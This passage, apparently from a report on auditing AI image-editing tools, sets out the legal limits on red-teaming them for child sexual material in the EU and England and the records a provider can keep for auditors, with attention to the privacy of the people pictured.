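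The EU's ban doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning a recognized justification for conduct that would otherwise be criminal. Under Recital 13, such a defence can cover legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's failures) and evaluation, if their purpose is to assess compliance with the ban. The recital doesn't create the defence, so testers have to check their own country's criminal law, and the answer might differ between countries.

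English law is stricter by default. The 1978 Act exempts people who need to make an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child for the prevention, detection or investigation of crime, for criminal proceedings, or for the intelligence services. A company testing its own product could argue that it is preventing crime, but it would be taking a considerable risk. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, under which ministers would authorize particular AI developers and child-protection organizations to do such testing. The scheme would protect only those authorized, so an independent researcher would still need to work through one of them.

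Without legal protection, a provider can still run the age gate with image generation switched off and record only whether the gate refuses. It can also test the age estimator on non-sexual portraits of people of known age. Neither test shows what the model would draw if the gate failed, so authorized testers would have to find that out.

### Records for an auditor

Many of the disagreements in the Grok study came from missing evidence, and a provider that keeps the right records can spare its auditors most of them. For each sampled decision, the auditor needs:

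- the picture that the user first uploaded, the final result, and the wording of every request in between;
- the answer at each gate, the value of each recorded field, and whether a person or a classifier recorded it;
- the versions of the policy, model, system prompt and classifiers in force at the time, with their thresholds;
- the age estimate and the proof of any consent check;
- the account type, and a code that links requests from the same account without naming its owner;
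- any complaint or appeal, and what the provider did about it.

The sample should include refusals as well as the pictures the tool delivered, since otherwise outsiders can't count the people it wrongly refused. The auditor should choose the cases, or at least the random numbers that select them, because a provider that picks its own examples will tend to pick clear ones, on which any two labelers would agree.

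These records intrude on the people in the photographs. The lecturer didn't ask anyone to store her portrait or a sexual edit of it. A provider can keep full records for a random sample and for complaints, delete the rest after a short period, and let auditors examine the pictures on its own systems without taking copies. Material that may be CSAM shouldn't enter the sample. The provider has to handle it under the law on reporting and preserving evidence, and the auditor can check the log of what it reported and when.
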